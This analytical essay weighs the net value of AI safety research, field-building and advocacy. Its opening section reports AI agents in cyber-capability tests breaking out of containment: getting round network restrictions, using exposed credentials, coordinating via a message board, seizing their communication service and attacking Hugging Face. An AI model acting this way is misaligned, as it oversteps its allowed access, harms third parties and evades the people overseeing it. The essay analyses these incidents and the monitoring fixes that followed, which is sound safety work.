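Testing how well a model can hack measures its capabilities, but it is also safety research if the purpose is to decide what protection the model needs. AISI is the clearest case, since it sells no models and tests them to warn people about their dangers. Anthropic's tests served a similar purpose, because the company uses the results to design safeguards for release. The harm in both cases should therefore count against safety research.

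OpenAI's case is mixed evidence that safety testing causes harm. The company says it runs tests like ExploitGym to choose safeguards before releasing a model, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which is capabilities research, and both traits contributed to the attack. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join in.

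The behaviour also began outside the safety tests. In May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get around OpenAI's network restrictions to fetch them. Days later, another agent in training used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to search for a missing file of protein data. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype, because it sometimes earned a reward.

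The test gave the agents an occasion to attack Hugging Face, but ordinary training had already taught them some of the habits they used in the attack. If the attack needed both, anyone who blames safety research for all of the harm should also blame capabilities research for all of it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Without safety research, companies would still train agents to be persistent, and some training tasks would still be broken. Companies would probably also measure hacking ability, because customers pay for AI that finds flaws in software. Similar behaviour would therefore be likely to appear somewhere, but it is harder to judge whether it would have done more damage.

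AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and released models have protections that these agents lacked. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its release safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

Customer use can produce more attacks than testing even at a much lower rate, because customers use a model far more than testers do. Suppose 5% of 1,000 test runs lead to an attack, for a total of 50. If safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold but customers give the model a million equally difficult tasks, there will be 500 attacks. Most customers don't ask for anything like ExploitGym, so the real number should be far lower. But some of the safeguards come from safety research, and a world without that research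 would lack them.

Testing can reveal such behaviour before release, but only if the testers notice it. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't use them on these tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Anthropic didn't find an incident from January until August. AISI did better. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

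The tests did produce a warning, but mostly by accident. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, although OpenAI's tests did find misbehaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra in time for the company to shelve it. The companies learned from the break-ins what their models would do when a task was hard and the boundaries were weak, and Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts if OpenAI hadn't gone public. That information was valuable, but some of the harm involved in getting it fell on other organisations, which hadn't agreed to take part.

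### Inherent and avoidable risk

Some of the risk in a test is inherent, meaning that testers can't remove it without losing what they want to learn. This risk counts against testing itself. The rest is avoidable, so it is a reason to test more carefully.

| Tester | Hard to remove without weakening the test | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filters off, hard tasks, plenty of time to reason, flaws in the containment that nobody knew about | Impossible tasks, a shared service through which agents could communicate, no monitoring of their reasoning, a slow response to warnings |
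| Anthropic | Filters off, realistic targets | An internet connection that nobody had checked for, no clear limits on what to attack, too little review of transcripts |
| AISI | Filters off, some internet access to download tools | Unrestricted internet access, no live monitoring, tasks that wrongly seemed to have no legitimate solution |

Most of the harm was probably avoidable. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the service that the agents were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests two days later. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well it would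 have worked, because OpenAI improved the monitors used in its investigation with hindsight. But OpenAI could have acted on the earlier warnings without new technology.

Anthropic's case looks like the simplest to prevent, and in July the company called it "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that by the end of August the company was describing an operational security failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later description is more worrying because a model willing to do harm makes every future containment mistake more dangerous, whereas someone can check an internet connection in an afternoon.

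AISI left the internet open because a human attacker would have access to it too. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to allow only some connections, which should keep much of the realism.

The inherent part will probably grow. People test a new model because they don't know what it can do, so they have to build the containment before they know how strong it needs to be. Using several barriers helps only if they fail independently. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, an agent gets past all of them one time in a thousand, but if those failures all come from a flaw in one shared service, the agent gets out one time in ten. OpenAI had several controls, and its agents got around them largely through a single service that supplied software packages.

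### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research prototype. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training agents to report a broken task or stop safely, which directly addresses one of the causes.

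Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. Reuters reports that by 31 August, after several weeks, it had resumed outside testing of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, and OODAloop reports that some of that training was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring then. Its tests before release now include a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no legitimate solution. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists new rules for outside testers among the changes. It also lists the transfer of 150 product engineers to security, but Gizmodo reports that this began in early April, so the July discoveries can't have caused it.

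AISI is introducing live monitoring and will check that each task has a legitimate solution. Its staff will also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Outside scrutiny has also increased. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it and judge whether a company's remedies would work. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Under terms announced in October, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*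 reports that Anthropic can't block publication, though it can ask METR to black out information in a few agreed categories.

Anyone who counts faster AI progress as a harm should count these pauses as a benefit. If OpenAI accounts for a fifth of progress at the frontier and lost two full weeks, the pauses would have delayed AI by nearly three days. On the higher of Christiano's figures, a year of all safety research speeds AI up by slightly more than that. The true delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI stopped only some of its work and may have caught up later. The new security rules also delayed some safety research, although OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work to the new test environments first.

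## Does drawing people and attention to AI risk help or harm?

Field-building brings people, money or attention to AI safety through student groups, fellowships, conferences, career advice, books and videos. It can do harm that a research paper can't, because a recruit may take her training to an AI company's main research team or start her own AI company.

### The size of the field

A few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. One person's count in September 2025 put the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work, up from 300 and 100 in their 2022 count. The technical side had been growing by about 21% a year and would reach roughly 750 people by autumn 2026 at that rate.

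These figures are rough estimates of the staff at organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many academics and several Chinese institutes. A researcher at one university centre listed with 10 people thought the right number was 18. The figures may also overcount, because some policy institutes on the list spend most of their time on other subjects.

Language models would have drawn people to AI safety even without recruiters, and 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to these models. It also says that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety. If so, safety researchers may be no larger a share of all AI researchers than in 2022, even though their number has doubled.

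### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal makes the usual argument for field-building in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). If you spend a few weeks persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of safety research, and she agrees, you lose a few weeks of your own research but the field gains decades of hers. This nearly doubles what you will achieve in your life.

The argument assumes that your own few weeks weren't unusually valuable, that people can be persuaded, that the friend wouldn't have come anyway, and that her work will do good. If the typical safety project does net harm, recruiting ten people to do more of it is ten times as bad. 80,000 Hours accepts that anyone who thinks most current safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid field-building, but adds that they could recruit for the kinds of work they approve of.

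80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has a staff of seven. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people only 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has added nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member.

The 10% is an assumption. The 1,000 is also surprisingly close to the 1,100 people counted across the whole field in 2025. Either BlueDot defines a safety job more broadly than that count does, or most of the field has taken its courses. The second is possible, since an introductory course is a natural first step for someone who has already decided to work on AI safety. But most of these people would have joined the field without the course, and the more of them there are among the 1,000, the harder it is to justify even the 10%.

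### What the recruits say

Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, on a team that funds field-building and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation the team was funding.

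| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS, a research fellowship | 2% |

Bergal acknowledges several problems with the survey. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of programmes Coefficient Giving funded. The answers mostly describe what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, before the public took much interest in AI and before MATS grew much larger.

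A larger problem is that a survey of people in or near the field leaves out nearly everyone whom recruiters put off or sent elsewhere. The programmes that respondents named also may not have changed their careers. About 197 of the 329 respondents named a programme. If a tenth of those 197 would otherwise have done something else, the programmes added about 20 careers, and if half would have, they added nearly 100.

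The career histories that Bergal collected show how much the effect of recruiting can vary, though she chose them herself and warns that they aren't representative. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, was fairly sure he would go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships helped change his mind. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But Julian Hazell, a grant-maker, thinks that without his fellowship he would probably still have ended up in AI governance, but later. Catherine Brewer, another grant-maker, guesses that her university friends made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. For people like Hazell and Brewer, recruiting adds months of work, which is useful but much less than a whole career.

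Several programmes can also count the same person's career among their results. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, listed seven influences on his career, including a book, a workshop and a *Harry Potter* fan novel.

### The harms Bergal considers

In an appendix, Bergal describes three ways field-building can do harm. It can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Her best guess is that field-building has done much more good than harm, but she says she bases this on an overall impression of the field's work and mostly doesn't discuss the counterarguments she has heard.

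80,000 Hours adds that recruiters can persuade people to leave more useful work. It thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones, partly because people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them and few give up on the subject after one bad impression. The claim about bad impressions is hard to check because, as 80,000 Hours admits, people who don't get involved are hard to survey.

People trained in AI safety may go on to work on capabilities. A commenter on Bergal's post called this a "big concern" but didn't know how large the effect was. Neither Bergal's appendix nor 80,000 Hours' list of ways to backfire covers it.

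### Where trainees go

The best evidence comes from MATS, which pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It received some 2,200 applications for about 120 places in the summer of 2026. Its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) describes what people from its first four programmes did next. Of the 72 who replied in time, 49% were working on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

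Two more people who worked on capabilities replied late, and MATS left them out of the percentages. Including them would raise the figure to 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading unless it also included the other alumni who replied late. According to the analysis, one of the three people was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another was doing "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Pretraining gives a model most of its general ability, so the first job is plainly capabilities work, but the third may not be.

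For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had been through nine fellowships. He found that around 80% still worked in AI safety, but he made the count quickly, judging by eye who qualified, and calls the figure directional. He estimated that 4.5%, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Some of those 30 may do legal work or sales. The sample also includes policy and journalism fellowships, whose alumni are less likely to build models.

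A reply under Bergal's post, evidently written by Kidd, gives later MATS career data, with eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

| Evidence | Safety jobs for each capabilities job |
|---|---|
| MATS analysis, counting independent researchers | 56 |
| MATS analysis, without independent researchers | 35 |
| The same, adding the two late replies | 12 |
| Clay's nine fellowships | about 18 |
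| MATS's later career data | 8 |

The last figure is the most useful because it doesn't seem to depend on who chose to answer a survey. About 85 alumni, more than half of the total, didn't answer the first survey, and people who have joined a pretraining team are probably less willing than most to tell a safety programme. MATS similarly says that its 2025 alumni survey is heavily skewed towards people who are successful and still engaged.

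The share of trainees who leave for capabilities work may also rise. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, roughly three times the number of people in technical AI safety in 2025. Some people will be counted more than once, since a fifth of those in Clay's sample had done more than one fellowship, and many fellows are still students. Even so, existing safety organisations are unlikely to hire most of the rest. AI companies can pay far more, and what fellows gain is useful to those companies too. In the 2025 survey, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research skills and strengthening their CVs.

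Kidd responded to this worry in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). To deter people who only wanted a job in AI, MATS paid less than an industry internship, asked applicants hard questions about AI safety, and recruited mainly through safety groups. Some of its alumni had founded organisations that hired others. He also thought that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, because they were typically already graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics.

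### How many capabilities researchers cancel one safety researcher?

Another commenter on Bergal's post defended MATS with a hypothetical example. In this example, 10,000 researchers work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a ratio of 10 to 1. MATS then trains 1,000 more people, and half go into each field. That makes 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1, which the commenter calls "much better".

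The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers has improved, but the world may be no better off. The 500 new safety researchers increase safety research by 50%, and the other 500 increase capabilities research by 5%. Christiano guesses that speeding up capabilities does ten times as much harm as an equal speedup of safety research does good. If he is right, the harm is 5% × 10 = 50%, which exactly cancels the benefit of the added safety research.

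If the programme produced eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, 889 of the same 1,000 trainees would go into safety and 111 into capabilities. Safety research would grow by 89% and capabilities research by 1.1%. That growth in capabilities research would do as much harm as an 11% increase in safety research does good, so the programme would do about eight times as much good as harm.

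More generally, if S people work on safety and K on capabilities, and C is Christiano's cost ratio, a programme breaks even when the number of safety researchers it produces for each capabilities researcher is

C × S / K.

| Safety researchers (S) | Capabilities researchers (K) | Break-even if C = 10 | Break-even if C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 600 | 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
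| 600 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The second row uses the 2025 count of technical safety researchers and the old guess that 100,000 people do AI research. On those numbers, a programme could send 16 people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety and still break even. Kidd gave a lower ratio in 2023, when he wrote that one more typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, since most of those did "pointless stuff like image generation". He now thinks the figure is probably nearer 100, though he doesn't consider 10 crazy.

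But the two MATS alumni at Anthropic were helping to train some of the most capable models in the world, not doing image generation. The third row therefore includes only people with a real influence on such models, using an assumed total of 5,000. With these changes, a programme needs 1.2 safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, or 3.6 if C is 30, both comfortably below the ratio of eight.

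A programme with an 8 to 1 record could still be harmful if some of its safety jobs are really capabilities jobs. A commenter under Bergal's post worried that much alignment work makes current models reliable enough for their development to continue but doesn't help align much more powerful ones. If half of the safety jobs were like this, the ratio would fall from 8 to 1 to 4 to 5. With the commenter's original numbers and a C of 10, that is slightly worse than breaking even.

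The other is that career records show where people went, not where they would have gone otherwise. If, without the programme, 850 of the 1,000 trainees would have worked on safety, 20 on capabilities and 130 outside AI, the programme has added only 39 safety researchers but 91 capabilities researchers. Safety research grows by 3.9% and the harm comes to 9.1%, so the programme does net harm despite its 8 to 1 record. If Kidd is right about his scholars, though, the 8 to 1 ratio understates the programme's benefit. For example, if 300 would have gone into safety and 400 into capabilities, the programme has added 589 safety researchers and taken 289 people away from capabilities.

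Nobody has measured this. Clay calls the question of what fellows would have done without their fellowships the "golden egg" and says that several people who run fellowships badly want the answer. Programmes could get some evidence by following up with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If those applicants mostly find safety jobs anyway, the fellowships add little. One MATS alumnus wrote that he probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and put the chance that this was a change for the better at less than 70%.

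The value of a new recruit also depends on how much time is left. One commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems of the day, but accepted that this matters much less for policy and communication. In a separate exchange, someone else wrote that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved.

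### Did worry about AI create the AI companies?

The most serious charge against field-building is that it influenced a handful of people who went on to start AI companies. In another comment under Bergal's post, the commenter argues that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to get people to think about existential risk. If those companies count as results of field-building, the commenter thinks it "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

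The case that the AI safety movement helped create AI labs is weakest for DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, considered AI the greatest risk of the century, but he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis also had scientific reasons to build it. The movement mainly helped them raise money. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They might well have found another investor, though few people at the time took the idea of human-level AI seriously.

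Evidence that the AI risk movement helped inspire OpenAI comes from Sam Altman, one of the company's founders. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, he wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023 he credited Yudkowsky, the institute's founder and best-known writer, with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have exaggerated, since Yudkowsky was by then a prominent critic of his company. But the movement also supplied money when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

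Anthropic has the closest connection to the movement and would probably not exist without it. Its founders started it in 2021 with safety as their stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on existential risk, led its first large funding round, and Bankman-Fried led the second.

It is much harder to say how much all this sped up AI. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from the University of Toronto, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, so the basic technology didn't depend on people worried about AI risk. They contributed an early conviction that much more powerful AI was possible and worth spending a great deal of money on. Christiano thinks OpenAI's GPT-3 sped up AI progress for this reason. Other companies would presumably have made the same bet eventually, so the harm depends on how much later they would have made it.

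Oliver Habryka, who blamed RLHF for much of ChatGPT's effect, finds it plausible but not obvious that field-building has been strongly net negative if the AI companies are counted among its effects. He argues that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few groups people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thinks this may outweigh the harm from acceleration.

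Bergal replies similarly. She doubts that the movement sped up AI enough for the world to lose much useful time. She thinks that without the movement, people would be facing the same dangers "more blindly" and with less time to prepare.

Both are right that the accounts should be consistent, but consistency alone doesn't show whether the harm or the benefit is larger. Suppose the movement brought powerful AI forward by two years. If a year of acceleration cancels ten years of safety progress, the movement must have brought safety research forward by 20 years to break even, which is nearly its entire history. If the ratio was one to one, it needed only two years, which it has very likely achieved. Christiano thinks the ratio was low in the early years, so the defence is reasonable, but it would fail if the acceleration was larger or the ratio slightly higher. Either way, the charge applies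 more to the movement than to its research, since Yudkowsky influenced Altman with arguments about how powerful AI could become, not with results in alignment.

Bergal expects new field-building to accelerate AI development much less than it did in the past, because so many other people are now interested in AI. Recruits who believed in human-level AI were rare in 2010, but there are now thousands of them, and the companies already exist. This seems right for the average recruit. Some people in the field still worry about recruits who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like, because they may see what to build next before others do. They argue that Anthropic caught up with older rivals partly because its staff took seriously the idea of AI that improves itself.

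Habryka thinks that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending on the incentives people face in the jobs it leads them to. He considers it bad when those jobs encourage people to build more powerful AI or become powerful themselves, and good when their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. This distinction may be more useful to a funder than an overall verdict on field-building. By this test, a fellowship that mostly supplies AI companies would do badly even if all its graduates joined safety teams. That seems too strict for someone who thinks those teams do valuable work, but it is a reasonable warning about where the graduates might work next.

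### Warnings that attract investors

Publicity about AI risk can do harm even if it recruits no one. Warning people that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also tells them that it may be worth an enormous amount of money or decide the outcome of a war. People who believe AI could be this valuable but doubt that it threatens humanity have a reason to invest in it. 80,000 Hours reports that some critics blame the AI safety field for speeding up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential.

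Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which Bergal lists among recent popular work on AI risk, was both a warning about AI and a case for investing in it. He argued that AI could automate AI research by about 2027, that controlling it would be very hard, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund with the same name, and a year later it was managing more than $1.5 billion. The fund used much of that money to buy shares from other investors, so it helped AI companies less than the total suggests.

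An investor's interest in AI does less harm when many others are already interested. Suppose a book leads people to invest an extra $1 billion in AI in a year when they would otherwise have invested $300 billion, roughly the middle of Habryka's estimate for 2023. Even if this 0.3% rise in investment speeds up progress by 0.3%, a year's progress arrives only about a day early. If it takes ten days of earlier safety work to offset one day of earlier AI progress, the book makes up for this by bringing safety work forward by 11 days. In 2010, when hardly anyone would fund a company that aimed at human-level AI, a single convinced investor could have had a much larger effect.

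The benefits of publicity have probably grown. Few officials would have acted on a warning about AI in 2010, when there was little to regulate. Governments now have institutes that test models, which 80,000 Hours counts among the results of the attention AI safety has received. A warning today reaches people who can act on it, and investors already know that AI is valuable. Publicity about AI risk therefore looks more likely to help than it did when the movement began, though a government might still respond to a warning by trying to build the technology first.

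The audience matters here, as it does when researchers decide where to publish an interpretability finding, but popular writers have less control over who reads their work. Bergal notes that most writing and videos reach few people, while a few reach a great many. Those few may spread because they are exciting or frightening rather than accurate. They can also tie the subject to one side in politics. According to 80,000 Hours, some critics think AI safety has become associated with liberal politics, and that this has slowed political agreement on what to do. If they are right, a campaign could persuade millions of people that AI is dangerous and still make an AI safety law harder to pass.

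## Is safety research still worth doing when the alternative is other safety work?

A funder who turns down a safety research project will usually give the money to another project, or to people who draft AI laws, lobby politicians or campaign to slow AI development. Research that does far more good than harm can still be the wrong choice if the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Research that nobody adopts

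A safeguard protects people only if AI companies use it, and some companies won't use a costly one without rules or public pressure. A simple model of this multiplies research effort, R, by governance effort, G, which includes advocacy. Suppose there are ten units of effort to divide between them. The last two columns show what happens if each kind of work can also reduce risk on its own.

| Research (R) | Governance (G) | R × G | R + G | √R + √G |
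|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Suppose the value is R × G, with nine units of research (R) and one of governance (G). Research as a whole is then worth 9, because the value would be zero without it, even if all ten units went to governance. But the ninth unit of research adds only 1, and it would add 8 in governance. Moving it would raise the total from 9 to 16. So research can be essential even when the next researcher would do more good elsewhere.

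If research and governance are perfect substitutes (R + G), moving a unit from research to governance makes no difference. If they are substitutes but a unit of governance does three times as much as a unit of research, the 9 and 1 split scores 12 and putting everything into governance scores 30. A critic should want to end research altogether only in a case like this. If they are substitutes with diminishing returns (√R + √G), moving a unit still helps, but it raises the score by 6% instead of 78%.

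Companies adopt some safeguards because customers like them, and a government could limit the size of training runs without any new safety research.

Research also accumulates, so stopping it today wouldn't reduce R to zero. Suppose past work has left 20 usable units of research and 2 of governance. The best use of ten more units is then to put them all into governance, which gives 20 × 12 = 240, compared with 29 × 3 = 87 for nine units of research and one of governance. But if only 5 of the original 20 research units still apply to new models, the best split is 3.5 units of research and 6.5 of governance. The best split therefore depends heavily on whether existing safety methods will work on the next generation of AI.

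### The case for advocacy

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that "we already know enough to act" and that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. Governments still don't require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although the idea is old and screening is fairly cheap. The post also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the risk from misaligned AI, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will carry out.

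According to the post, this is because the people who make and enforce AI policy mostly don't believe the problem exists. By its estimate, most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber" and one mentioned "takeover". Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

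The UN count relies on exact words. A commenter found that about 7% of the submissions raised concerns about losing control of AI, though fewer than 1% discussed anything like human extinction.

To show what political will could achieve, the post cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is and 7% under a strong international agreement that slows AI development. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%. By his revised estimate, an agreement would reduce the risk by about 26 percentage points, so a campaign that raised the chance of an agreement by one percentage point would reduce the risk by about 0.26 points. That would be an excellent result, but nobody knows how many campaigns could achieve it.

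The evidence on persuasion is mixed. The post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates have to repeat themselves. Such a small effect is also a reason to expect slow results. But one campaigner working alone in Canada assembled a cross-party group of MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

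American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, according to the post. This ratio counts only policy researchers, not technical ones, so it mainly supports moving people within governance. But the post also says only about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in non-technical AI safety work do advocacy. Adding the 600 technical researchers counted in 2025 gives about ten researchers for each advocate, close to the 9-to-1 split in the example.

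The author would prefer one advocate for each researcher, or even three. If value really were R × G, a ratio of 3.6 researchers to one advocate would score 17, an even split would score the maximum of 25, and three advocates to one researcher would score 18.75. Going past an even split to three advocates per researcher would therefore lose most of the possible gain.

### Replies to the case for advocacy

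One commenter doubted that today's best practices would be enough. The author replied that these practices are meant for current and near-term systems, not superintelligence, and that people would learn whether they work by applying them. That is a good reply for faults that show up in use, but it is weaker for a model that hides its faults, because people may need new research to notice that the practices have failed.

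Others think that political attention comes without much advocacy, because AI keeps alarming people, but that good proposals are missing when it arrives. They point to 2023, when concern about AI rose suddenly and the best-known response was a call for a six-month pause. The head of CeSIA accepts that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than every campaigning group combined, but reports that officials in their meetings treated the model as a cybersecurity problem or as hype. The head of CeSIA concludes that a crisis leads to good policy only if somebody has prepared people to understand it.

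Advocacy can also backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. The post replies that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. But both problems could get worse.

Some research is also advocacy. The author shows policymakers a study of dangerous behaviour by leading AI models in almost every presentation, and considers it the best demonstration available. Studies like this increase G as well as R, so the next unit of research may be worth more than the model implies. The author doesn't want research to stop, and tells readers to discount the argument because CeSIA does the kind of work the author recommends.

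The model also assumes that a researcher would be as good at advocacy as an advocate. If the split between research and advocacy is 9 to 1, a researcher who moves to advocacy and adds nothing to G lowers value from 9 to 8. To keep it at 9, she must be at least an eighth as effective as a typical advocate, since 8 × 1.125 = 9. That is a low threshold, but a brilliant researcher who alienates ministers might not meet it. The threshold is higher when the split is more even.

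### Research needs time and the power to stop

The same effort could also go toward slowing AI development. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that safety research depends on this slowdown. They discuss governments that might race to build AGI before their rivals, and give two reasons why racing would make safety research less useful.

Their first argument uses a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a level of capability it can handle safely and a level it has reached. Alignment research raises the first, capabilities research raises the second, and evaluations show when the second is about to overtake the first. That helps only if the developer can then stop, which is hard in a race. Suppose evaluations catch 80% of dangerous models and developers hold back 10% of the models that fail. Then 8% of dangerous models are stopped.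 Improving the evaluations to catch 90% would raise that to 9%, while getting developers to hold back half of the models that fail would instead raise it to 40%.

The second argument is that if a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. A team working at the same rate would then make half as much progress at each level. Hiring twice as many people might make up the difference, but not for work in which each step has to wait for the one before.

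Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs powerful models, both to study and to do some of the research, so slowing AI would slow alignment too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that researchers may need such models, but argue that racing leaves less time with each one. They also expect competition to pull people and AI systems away from safety work. That seems likely inside AI companies, although rapid progress has also drawn new people into safety research.

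On this view, an extra year of delay is worth more if many people use it to make AI safer, and their research is worth more if they have time to finish it. The paper supports putting some effort into slowing AI, but it doesn't establish how much, because it doesn't show that an additional campaigner could slow a race between governments.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list five kinds of catastrophe, and technical alignment alone removes only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others include a war to stop a rival from building AGI, and people gradually handing over power to AI systems that each do what they are told. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that well-aligned agents can still produce harmful results together. It calls for more funding to make institutions resilient, but says alignment research still has value. Neither factor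 in R × G is sufficient alone, so the fact that alignment isn't enough doesn't show that too many researchers work on it.

### What it costs to avoid whole topics

People can also shift effort between research topics, for example to avoid speeding up AI. Paul Christiano agrees that researchers should prefer projects with smaller side effects, all else being equal. But he guesses that refusing to work on 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%.

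A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose the field has ten topics with ten researchers each, and each topic's output grows with the square root of its staff, because people who work on the same problem get in one another's way. The table shows how much of its output the field loses if it avoids three topics.

| Change | Loss if all topics are equally productive | Loss if the three avoided topics are twice as productive |
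|---|---|---|
| Cut every topic's staff by 30% | 16% | 16% |
| Drop three topics and move their staff to the other seven | 16% | 36% |
| Drop three topics and lose their staff | 30% | 46% |

Dropping three ordinary topics does as much damage as losing 30% of all researchers, even if nobody leaves the field. The loss reaches Christiano's range if the avoided topics are better than average. It is then 2.2 times the loss from a general 30% cut if the staff move to other topics, and 2.8 times if they leave the field. The avoided topics might well be better than average, since a method that works on real products tends to help both safety and sales. The loss would be larger if researchers on the other seven topics needed results from these three.

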